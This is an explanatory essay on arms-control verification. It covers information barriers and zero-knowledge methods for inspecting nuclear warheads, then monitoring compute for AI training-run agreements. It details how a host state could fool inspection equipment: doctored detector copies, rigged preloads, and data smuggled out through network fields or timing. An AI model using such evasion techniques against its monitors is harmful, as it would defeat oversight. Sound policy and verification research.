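| Is it symmetrical? | No detector bank more than 15% from the average | 7% at most | Green |

To find the mass, the computer starts with the neutron count, which in this case indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240. With a ratio of 0.06, there must be 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, and the two together weigh 2,120 grams. (A real calculation would include the rarer isotopes.)

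The system reports oxide only if it detects both extra neutrons and a gamma ray at 871,000 electronvolts. Oxygen in the material releases the extra neutrons when particles from the plutonium strike it, and oxide samples tend to show the gamma ray. In this container the extra neutrons exceed the limit but the gamma ray is missing, so the system reports no oxide. Requiring both signs makes a false alarm less likely but also makes it easier for some oxide to pass undetected.

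Eight banks of neutron detectors surround the container to test for symmetry. Suppose they record 100, 104, 97, 102, 95, 108, 99 and 103 counts a second. The average is 101, and the reading furthest from it, 108, is about 7% higher. If that bank had recorded 126 instead, the average would have been about 103 and the reading 22% above it, which would have turned the light red.

The inspector sees six green lights and learns that the pit contains more than 500 grams of plutonium, but not that it contains 2,120. A 600-gram disc of old weapons-grade plutonium metal would produce the same six lights, so the host could melt the pit, cast three such discs and claim to have given up three pits. The threshold was low because the United States was willing to say publicly only that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams.

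Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a threshold far below the real value makes the test less meaningful. They suggest that designers may also set thresholds low because shielding and the plutonium itself absorb radiation. At 600,000 electronvolts, 2.4 millimetres of plutonium stops half the gamma rays, so a detector mostly picks up those from near the surface. The ratio test could therefore miss material of a different grade deeper inside. Uranium is even harder to measure because a little shielding hides its gamma rays. Measuring it reliably usually requires firing neutrons into the container from outside. The six tests of 2000 would not have worked on a weapon that contained only uranium.

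### Who handles the machine last

The Russian visitors saw the correct lights, but they had no independent proof that the measurement determined which lights came on, because the Americans had built the machine, approved it and operated it in their own laboratory. Like CargoScan at Votkinsk, a warhead measuring system needs both certification for the host and authentication for the inspector. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001) describes authentication as including a check for hidden features that would let a false item pass.

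Each side can achieve its own aim fairly easily if it has the machine to itself. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) attributes the difficulty to both sides wanting to be the last to examine it in private. With the last access, an inspector could add a transmitter, or a host could wire the green light to stay on.

The problem gets worse once the machine has measured a secret item, because the host can no longer be sure that no trace of the secret remains inside. The host will therefore not let the inspectors take the machine apart to check for cheating. They have to gain confidence in it before the measurement, or by examining an identical machine.

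The Trilateral experts considered letting the IAEA supply the equipment. The host states would then have examined it using undisclosed methods, perhaps for as long as 18 months. If they rejected it, they might not have explained why or returned it. The experts preferred to have the host states build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to study and seal the others.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron developed this into a full procedure. The two sides design the system together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors then randomly choose one for the inspection and at least one more to take home. They can test the copies they take home in any way they like, because those copies will never be used to measure a warhead. With the neutron detectors of 1989, the inspector had supplied the copies and the host had chosen among them.

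How well this deters cheating depends on how many copies the host makes and how many the inspectors take home. Suppose the host makes ten, and the inspectors choose one to use and two to take home. Doctoring all ten would guarantee that the inspectors take a doctored copy home, while doctoring only one would leave just a 10% chance that they use it. The host's best choice would be to doctor three, which gives it a 17.5% chance that the inspectors use a doctored copy and take home two honest ones. But the inspectors would also have a 53% chance of taking home at least one doctored copy. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise a doctored machine and that nobody alters the chosen copy afterwards. That copy stays in the host's building, so the inspectors depend on seals and cameras to protect it.

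Testing the machine on site is also difficult. The inspectors would like to run surprise tests with a sample of known plutonium, but the host owns the plutonium and would know which sample they were using. Engineers have proposed an electronic device that imitates a detector's signals. It would let inspectors test the computers without the host's plutonium, but it could not test the detectors.

A simple machine is easier to check because there are fewer places to hide something. Between 2005 and 2008, an American project instead used as many ordinary commercial products as possible. Its designers reasoned that neither side would have had much chance to tamper with goods made for the open market, especially if the buyer did not disclose their purpose. But the system ran a version of Windows from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, while the software for each computer in an earlier system,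 from 2000, would have fitted on a floppy disk. White concludes that the commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

The same project simplified the unit that turned measurements into a yes or no, replacing a general-purpose computer with a single 8-bit microcontroller, a very basic kind of chip that dates from the 1970s. The engineers also replaced the battery-powered clock with a system that estimated the date from two weak radioactive sources that decayed at different rates.

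The AVNG came closer to being jointly built. After the Trilateral Initiative ended, American and Russian laboratories continued the work under another agreement. They demonstrated the finished machine in June 2009 at Sarov, a closed Russian nuclear city, where the authorities had certified it for use. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron describe it as more an exploration of joint development than a true example of it. The IAEA had not authenticated the machine, which it would have had to do before relying on the results.

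### The British and Norwegian exercise

Like most countries that might one day have to trust an information barrier, Norway has no nuclear weapons. In 2007 it began developing one with Britain. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, calls the collaboration the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Norwegian reviewers had argued that other countries might distrust a barrier designed only by scientists from nuclear-armed states.

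The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a prototype with a germanium detector and a battery-powered box of standard electronic parts. The box showed a red or green light and immediately deleted all other information. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any of the box's modules and then take the original away to examine. After the measurement, they could still examine everything except the module that had processed the data.

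Britain and Norway tested the barrier in Norway in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement of an imaginary bomb called Odin. To avoid spreading real secrets, the countries exchanged roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons playing the inspectors. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal common in industry, replaced the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the Odin parts moved between containers, and got a green light each time. They checked the other containers with ordinary detectors, since finding no radiation reveals no secrets.

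The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the whole process. They could not determine whether the first container had held a bomb, because the barrier checked only whether the declared radioactive material was present. This left the initialisation problem unsolved. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the project, judged the barrier weaker in this respect than the three attributes of the Trilateral Initiative.

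The exercise also showed how easily people can undermine a careful design. The host had too few escorts, and inspectors were sometimes alone with the containers. The host's staff were supposed to take all the measurements, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them. At a real weapons plant, an inspector alone with a container and an ordinary detector could have recorded the information the barrier was meant to hide. The host also supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and the players only pretended to authenticate it. The exercise was therefore a good test of whether a barrier fits into an inspection, but a weak test of protection against cheating.

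Over the next five years the partners adapted the barrier to plutonium. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative further research*, it checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. Göttsche and Kirchner describe the early results as fairly satisfactory, with some bias. Norwegian scientists kept studying the method. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) examined its two attributes, plutonium-239 and the isotope ratio. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) tried it on used reactor fuel in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*.

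### Why no treaty has used a barrier

The Trilateral Initiative closed in September 2002. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from checking this kind of material. That assessment was rather optimistic, since the parties had still not agreed on how to authenticate the equipment, what to do if a container failed, when the agency could stop monitoring plutonium, or who would pay. One informal estimate put the cost at $10 million a year.

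These problems seem minor compared with the political ones. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It planned to submit whole pits, but Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. In 2000 the two countries also signed a separate agreement on disposing of plutonium, which drew attention away from the initiative. The new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin then decided to end the initiative. Mayhew thinks the technical disputes could probably have been resolved with more time, and the continued work on the AVNG supports this.

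As far as the public record shows, no treaty has ever used an information barrier to check a warhead. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) looked back on 30 years of research and still discussed equipment for future treaties. The nearest precedent is probably the neutron counting at Soviet missile bases, where inspectors saw the numbers. Information barriers have gone unused mainly because no treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. New START did not, and even its inspections of missiles and bombers stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

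Information barriers have therefore been demonstrated only between partners who wanted them to work. The demonstrations showed that a machine could measure a real pit and display only agreed answers, but not that it would withstand a government determined to fool it or steal information from it. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017), reviewing its joint research with Britain, identified the overarching lesson as the balance between protecting information and providing enough of it.

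Research on authentication has continued. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory web page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a paper from 30 January 2026 on detecting tampering in gamma-ray detectors. The paper's method builds on fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a system large numbers of unusual inputs. If two supposedly identical detectors respond differently, somebody may have altered one of them.

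## Comparing warheads without recording a secret

An information barrier like the one built for the AVNG records a warhead's secrets and then hides them, so both sides have to trust its electronics. Since 2012, physicists at Princeton, MIT and Sandia National Laboratories have tried to build instruments that never hold the secrets in readable form, so that nobody has to trust the electronics to hide them.

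The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace it to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Zero-knowledge proofs are now used in electronic voting and online auctions, and some researchers propose using them to check AI models.

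In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the method with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If the buckets in each pair match, the tenth pair probably matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts again. Suppose he finds 670 marbles in both. The bags must be equal, but he can't tell whether each bucket started with 640 and gained 30, or started with 620 and gained 50. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there was only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave that pair uncounted.

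### The 2014 proposal

The physicists first planned to fill pairs of neutron detectors with matching random counts, like the buckets. Two years later, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a simpler method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A beam of fast neutrons passes through a warhead and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through the dense parts, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. The host prevents this by loading the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture.

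The two sides first agree on a total, *N*, that every detector should show at the end. The host privately measures a genuine warhead to find the expected count *n* at each position. It then exposes each detector to neutrons until it holds about *N* − *n* counts, and covers the detectors so nobody can see them. The inspector receives several of these preloaded sets and randomly chooses which set goes behind a trusted reference warhead and which go behind the items under inspection. Both sides monitor the beam during the exposure. Afterwards they uncover the detectors and count. If an item is genuine, every detector shows about *N*, just as it would if the beam had passed through empty air.

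The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid on the verge of boiling. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Bubbles from the host's preload look the same as bubbles from the inspection, so the inspector sees only the total. People can count the bubbles in a photograph without relying on a computer.

The total also has to hide *n* in its random scatter. Neutron counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* counts, when the average is *m*, is e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. If *j* of the *k* bubbles came from the preload, the other *k* − *j* came through the warhead. Adding up all the possible values of *j*, from 0 to *k*, gives

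P(*k*) = Σ [e^(−(*N*−*n*)) (*N*−*n*)^*j* / *j*!] × [e^(−*n*) *n*^(*k*−*j*) / (*k*−*j*)!] = e^(−*N*) *N*^*k* / *k*!

The two exponentials multiply to e^(−*N*), and the binomial theorem reduces the rest to *N*^*k* / *k*!. The result is a Poisson distribution with average *N*, which does not depend on *n*. The inspector could have produced the same numbers by exposing empty detectors to the beam, and so learns nothing from them about the warhead.

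This works only if the preload is random too. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and *n* is 300, and the host puts exactly 700 bubbles in the detector every time. The totals would still average 1,000, but they would typically vary by about 17 (the square root of 300) instead of 32 (the square root of 1,000). An inspector who saw enough totals could work out *n* from the scatter.

Here is an invented example with two detectors and an agreed total of 1,000.

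| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average count through a genuine warhead (secret) | 300 | 600 |
| Host's preload (secret) | 700 | 400 |
| Average total with a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average count through a fake | 400 | 600 |
| Average total with the fake | 1,100 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector might see 981 and 1,024, both well within the normal scatter. With the fake, detector A would show about 1,100. A genuine warhead would produce a reading that far from 1,000 only about once in 600 tries. But the inspector also learns from the failed test that the fake lets through about 100 more neutrons at that point than the real warhead does.

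The host could make the fake pass by preloading detector A with 600 counts instead of 700. The inspector's random choice is meant to prevent this. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host would need a different preload for each, and the inspector would pair them wrongly half the time. If every wrong pairing were detected, the host would have a 50% chance of getting through one round and about a 3% chance of getting through five. The host might instead preload both sets with 650 counts, halfway between the two values. The genuine warhead would then average 950 counts and the fake 1,050, and in a single round either result could be attributed to chance. Over ten rounds, however, the shortfall and the excess would each total 500 counts, five times the normal scatter of the sum.

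### Aluminium and steel cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead, and put seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They exposed each pattern ten times, for about four minutes each time, and aimed for a combined total of 1,191 bubbles in each detector.

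A pattern identical to the reference passed. Chance alone would produce deviations at least as large as those measured about 47% of the time. Of the four fakes the team then tried, three failed overwhelmingly: a mirror image of the pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and chance would produce deviations at least as large as its own 1.3% of the time. Inspectors who rejected any item with a probability below 5% would have caught this fake but would also have rejected one genuine item in 20, while a 1% limit would have let the fake through. Counting more bubbles would make the test more sensitive, because the random scatter grows only with the square root of the total.

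The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It also fell slightly short of zero knowledge, because the team based its preloads on only ten measurements of the reference, which left small errors in them. If a host used the same preloads for many genuine warheads, the random scatter would average out and the errors would start to become visible. Philippe and colleagues point out that the host can make these errors as small as it likes by measuring its reference for longer.

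They also calculated how well random choice would deter cheating with ten items. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes beside the one reference warhead, along with nine false preloads that match the fakes. The host has a one in ten chance of escaping detection because the only honest preload ends up behind the reference. Otherwise, at least one item doesn't match its preload. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 19%. A second round would reduce that to under 4%.

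### The MIT resonance methods

Fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in much the same way. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape and still pass the inspection. Researchers at MIT looked for a measurement that would detect the swap.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method based on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which high-energy photons make each isotope emit gamma rays at its own energies. The host adds a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that the inspector does not know, so the detectors record the combined signal from the warhead and foil. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the team's later MIT experiment, which used this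 method to compare stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads with a beam of up to 2.52 million electronvolts.

The group then turned to slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs strongly at particular energies. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian simulated hiding the shape of a hollow sphere with a "reciprocal" object, which is thick where the sphere is thin and thin where it is thick. If the beam crosses a thickness *x* of plutonium in the sphere and *T* − *x* in the reciprocal, it crosses a total of *T* everywhere, so the image is flat. The fractions of the beam transmitted through the two objects multiply, whereas bubble counts add, but *x* still cancels: e^(−μ*x*) × e^(−μ(*T*−*x*)) = e^(−μ*T*), where μ measures how strongly the material absorbs. The simulated measurements took less than a second. The host would have to machine an accurate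 reciprocal for every warhead design and keep it secret.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the reciprocal with a stack of flat plates and used a single detector that forms no image. They calculated each neutron's energy from its flight time, since more energetic neutrons arrive sooner. Their genuine object was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 millimetres of tungsten, standing in for the two main isotopes of weapons-grade plutonium. The first filter contained another 9 millimetres of tungsten. An inspector who calculated from the spectrum that the beam had crossed 12 millimetres of tungsten would learn only that the object contained no more than that.

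In about five minutes per object, the test rejected two cylinders with the wrong proportions of the metals, 50:50 and 10:90 instead of 90:10. Reactor-grade plutonium, at about 60:40, would be somewhat harder to detect. A box with the same thickness of each metal along the beam as the reference object passed when it faced the detector squarely, but failed when the team turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. An accurate copy passed at all three angles. The host has to change the filter for every angle, because an inspector who saw several angles through one filter could compare the results and start to distinguish the object's features from the filter's.

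The method requires the host to remove the plutonium pit from the weapon before the test, while inspectors watch, because the warhead's conventional explosive contains a lot of hydrogen, which scatters slow neutrons. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. Also, no one has proved that the spectrum of a real pit couldn't be imitated by another mixture of elements.

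The 2019 experiment also needed an electron accelerator. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that used a commercial neutron generator and a flight path of only two metres. Within two hours it identified the isotopes in real uranium and plutonium, and the team's analysis came within 5% of the known uranium enrichment and 6% of the plutonium composition. This accuracy is encouraging for detecting fakes, but the measurements used no filter or barrier, so they also show how much an unprotected spectrum would reveal.

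Two months later, some of the same researchers reported a way to avoid recording the spectrum. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit built from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, with no software, that counts neutrons only in agreed slices of time. One slice covered neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs. The other covered neutrons that neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs strongly, to correct for anything else that blocks the beam. The ratio of the two counting rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium behind a disguising foil and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference six times the measurement error.

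This brings back an information barrier, but a much simpler one, because the raw detector signal reaches only 15 of the circuit's parts. The fake was easy to detect because its enrichment was at the opposite extreme from the real item's. The generator's output also varied by more than 15% on one day, and the main result comes from two steadier days. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape, and they leave its certification procedure to later work.

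### Sandia's rotating mask

Preloads and filters are secret, so inspectors can't freely examine the equipment once the host has prepared it. Marleau (2025) argues in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the Princeton and MIT methods therefore still have a physical information barrier. His group at Sandia developed CONFIDANTE, an instrument that compares two items directly and doesn't need to hold any secret information.

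A single detector sits at the centre of a rotating mask, with one item on each side. The mask has an opening on one half wherever the other half is solid, so whenever it covers part of the left-hand item, it uncovers the same part of the right-hand one. If the items are identical, the detector's total stays constant as the mask turns, apart from random variation.

In a Poisson process the variance, a measure of scatter, equals the average, so a much larger variance is a clear sign that the mask is changing the signal. In *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, Marleau and Krentz-Wee first put two small neutron sources on one side only. The counts averaged 228 per degree of rotation, with a variance of 1,220. When they added an identical pair on the opposite side, the average rose to 378 and the variance fell to 391.

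Tests with plutonium oxide took much longer. *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2018) describes an experiment in which two matching hemispheres gave a steady rate over 25 hours. After the team turned one hemisphere by 90 degrees, 15 hours of data were enough to show a mismatch. Data from 48 hours also produced an image of the difference between the two. The host could prevent this by not recording the mask's angle, since the test needs only the scatter.

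The latest version replaces the computer with a counter and two alarms. Inspectors may first open the instrument and test it with a trusted neutron source. The host then sets the mask to an angle of its choice, and the inspectors start the count and learn only whether the total went above or below agreed limits. To test the procedure, the Sandia team imitated rings by moving small sources in circles. Some pairs had equal radii and others differed by two centimetres. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports that across twenty trials the alarm rates for mismatched items agreed with the team's model. This supports the model, but an accurate model may still predict that the instrument will miss some fakes.

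In August 2025 the team took CONFIDANTE and a gamma-ray version, COGNIZANT, to Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. They measured two assemblies that resembled nuclear weapons but had no explosives or electrical parts. According to Marleau, both instruments collected enough data to demonstrate a match and a mismatch. The team had planned to measure one assembly twice to produce the match if the plant could not provide an identical pair. It probably did so, because it measured only two assemblies and also needed a mismatch. If so, the trial did not test how the instruments respond to the small differences between two real warheads of the same type.

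### Where the first trusted warhead comes from

All these methods can show that items are alike, but not that they are warheads. Soon after the 2014 proposal, Sandia assembled a panel of specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control to examine it. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues report in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the panel objected that the items a host declared could all match one another and still be equivalent to "an empty container". Ordinary templates have the same initialisation problem, and the panel saw no way to solve it without a warhead that inspectors already trusted.

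The usual suggestion is to take the trusted warhead from a deployed missile. Engel and Danagoulian imagine an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors choose a weapon at random and stay with it until the host has dismantled it. But the 2014 method requires the same trusted warhead at every later inspection, so somebody would have to guard it, under seals both sides trusted, until the treaty ended. CONFIDANTE is more flexible because inspectors can compare items in a chain and add a trusted one later. But small permitted differences might add up along a long chain, so the last item could differ noticeably from the first.

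Misalignment could reveal a warhead's shape. If an item stands slightly to one side of where the host assumed, detectors along its internal edges will count too many neutrons on one side and too few on the other. Suppose each detector should reach 5,000, the total that Glaser and Goldston (2015) used in simulations, and one of them averages 25 too many. The normal scatter is about 71, so a single test may not show the error. After 100 inspections with the same error, the excess would be 2,500 against a scatter of about 707, and an inspector who had kept the figures could see an edge. The beam must also deliver the right dose. In the two-detector example, if it failed to switch on, the inspector would find 700 and 400 bubbles and could subtract each from 1,000 to get the warhead's counts.

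The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone read their counts. Inspectors could still check that each detector had reached the total, but would not know where it had been placed. The panel was less sure whether the overall spread of counts from a failed test might still reveal something.

A failed test can expose secret information even when nobody is cheating. An inspector who has only seen an instrument pass items cannot be sure it would reject a fake, so he will want to see it reject one. In the 2014 design, measuring a known fake against the preload for a real warhead would expose part of that preload. Inspectors could instead use a harmless object with its own preload, but this would test the detectors without testing their response to that warhead.

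Repetition can help only so much because each measurement takes time. A cryptographer whose test catches a cheat half the time can run it 20 times in an instant and reduce the risk of deception to about one in a million. Twenty rounds at the pace of the Princeton experiment would take more than 13 hours for one item at one angle. The Sandia panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per warhead. Stronger neutron sources would shorten the measurements, and Sandia designed COGNIZANT to tell relevant objects apart within an hour.

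The panel also noticed that a zero-knowledge proof alone would not convince every government in a disarmament treaty. Only the person who chose the challenges can be sure that the proof was honest, because the two participants could have invented the record together. Other governments would want evidence that the host and the inspector had not done so. They might have to send their own inspectors, or at least help choose which detectors went behind which warheads.

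## Checking the use of AI computing power

A warhead changes little between inspections, but a training run ends and leaves only records and a set of weights. An inspector who wants to know what a data centre computed last month has to rely on the host's records or on equipment that recorded the work as it happened.

The agreement that Daley imagines between the United States and China would ban undeclared training runs above a compute threshold, but it would not limit how capable either country's models became. Its purpose would be to let each government know when the other was about to start a large training run, so that it had less reason to begin an expensive emergency programme out of fear. Daley thinks this would appeal only to governments that expect any lead in AI to be temporary, because a country that expected its lead to become permanent would gain more from surprise.

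National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare extracts from these records with lists of chips, and could request managed access if it found a discrepancy.

### What the inspector needs to know

To find out whether a site carried out a large undeclared run, the inspector needs several kinds of information, and each could also help a rival.

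| What the inspector needs to know | How it helps answer the question | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the site has, and of what type | It sets an upper limit on the computing done there | How much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis |
| How the chips connect | Training one large model usually requires fast links between thousands of chips | How the developer organises training, and where its bottlenecks are |
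| How busy the chips were | It shows how much of the limit the site used | The timing of experiments, and how often the equipment fails |
| What the chips were computing | It separates training from serving customers | Algorithms, training data, and military or intelligence jobs |

Suppose the threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure in an American reporting rule of 2023 that has since lapsed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A site with 100,000 such chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, and one with 10,000 would take about 290. But the first site could also answer customers' questions all year without training anything, so counting its chips would not show whether it had done a training run above the threshold.

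Existing laws rely on developers to report how much computing power they use to train their models. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but neither its law nor the American rule created an independent technical check on the reported figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Six approaches to verification

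*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is the broadest survey of the options. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It divides the inspector's task into checking that declared work is what the host says it is, checking that it meets the rules, accounting for all computing done at known data centres, and looking for hidden ones.

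Three of the six approaches use equipment. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip did. Network taps, devices attached to the data cables, could copy what the chips send to one another. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much work a site was doing, to compare with the work it had declared. The other three approaches rely on people. They are programmes that encourage employees to report violations, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies.

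Features inside the chips could provide the most complete information about how they are used, and manufacturers already include some, such as trusted execution environments, to protect customers' data. But a government would have to trust chips that a rival's companies might have designed. Taps and sensors partly avoid this problem because engineers could add them to existing machines.

Governments could start on the personnel approaches soonest because they need no new technology, but these approaches are also the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. An engineer who answers questions about a training run may reveal how it works, and the interviewer cannot forget the answer. Intelligence agencies keep whatever they find useful, as the United States did with UNSCOM's intercepts. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how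 many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any one approach could verify compliance by itself. This is rather optimistic, because some approaches share weaknesses. Taps and power meters, for example, would probably both depend on a small computer cluster that the two sides trusted, and on guards to prevent tampering with the equipment, so one failure could undermine both. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

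Equipment at a declared site also cannot detect undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the smallest site that outsiders could detect at about 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. The figure comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site just below that size could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months.

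A host might also divide a training run among many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) compares buying chips for this purpose in small lots to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, a practice that financial investigators know how to detect. Inspecting just one site might expose the rest.

### Recording the work and rerunning samples

At a known data centre, taps could work with sampling. The tap copies the traffic on a cable and calculates a hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint of the data. Changing any part of the data would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same hash. The host keeps the data, and the inspector receives the hash but cannot work out the weights or code from it. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap can calculate the hash from the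 encrypted data, so the host keeps the keys as well.

The hash commits the host to one version of the record. Weeks later the inspector picks some segments of the record at random, and the host feeds the stored data for those segments into a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster first checks that the data match the hashes. It then reruns the declared computation and compares the output with the recorded one. The inspector learns only whether the outputs match. This information barrier serves the same purpose as the coloured lights on a warhead detector.

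To rerun part of a training run in this way, the cluster would need a record of what the chips sent one another. Thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results during training, so one chip's work can be reproduced only with the numbers it received from others. With those numbers, a small cluster could repeat one server's share of the work without repeating the entire run.

Suppose the host has misdeclared 1% of the segments. Each randomly chosen segment has a 99% chance of being honest, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the false ones is 0.99^300, or just under 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one:

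1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. If a site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and a segment is one minute of one server's work, it produces 540 million segments a month. Rerunning 300 of them would take one similar server five hours.

Whether 1% is small enough to ignore depends on the threshold. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of the capacity would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations but only about ten months to reach 10^25. The inspector would need 3,200 checks to have a 96% chance of catching false entries in 0.1% of the record, but ten checks would have a 99.9% chance of finding a hidden run that used half the site.

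This calculation assumes that the taps capture all the relevant traffic, that the host commits to its records before it knows which segments the inspector will choose, and that the host cannot withhold incriminating segments. It also assumes that the rerun detects every false segment. If it missed half of them, the chance of catching the host in 300 checks would fall to 78%.

Honest segments also have to match. Chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation if they add numbers in a different order, so the comparison needs some tolerance. If one honest segment in a thousand still failed, an honest host would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. But a wider tolerance would make cheating harder to detect.

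*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats false alarms as a threat to deterrence as well as to honest hosts. A cheat who can blame a mismatch on a faulty chip has less to fear from being caught. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system until they know its ordinary errors, and to agree on a series of further disclosures that would establish whether the cause was malfunction or malice. The paper does not yet specify that series. An honest host would also have to give up more information with each disclosure because of a fault.

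However, the inspector can deter cheating without catching every violation. A government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to evade detection every time, whereas one that attacked the system openly could keep trying after a failure. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

### Doing without a machine both sides trust

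The trusted cluster brings back the authentication problem that held up warhead detectors, because each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard. Cankaya thinks neither side could trust a complex chip it had not made, even after inspecting it. In his design, each side uses simple machines of its own to check the other's results, and the data never leave the host's site, even in encrypted form. The inspector's machines can process secret data because they are cut off from the outside world and can release only the agreed answer.

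*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of such a system, a gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector's processors calculate the hashes, and the host must make sure they send nothing else. A splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of everything going to the inspector. The host calculates the same hashes from its own data and compares the two sets. An extra message from the inspector's device would show up as a difference, even if the host did not know what was inside the device.

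The gateway also has to stop the host from smuggling results out of the data centre. Network messages contain fields whose values the sender can choose freely, such as the number that starts a connection. A host could use these fields to carry secret data a few digits at a time, or encode the data in tiny delays between messages. To prevent this, the gateway changes the timing of messages and replaces the values in the free fields with random numbers. Both sides help generate these numbers, so neither can use them to send a message.

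The gateway records what enters and leaves the building, not what the chips send one another, so this design would not directly detect a hidden training run. It aims to prevent the results of such a run from leaving unnoticed. That would make a hidden model less useful, but Daley's agreement is meant to provide warning of a run before it finishes. The same group is working on taps inside the cluster, which would be closer to what the agreement requires.

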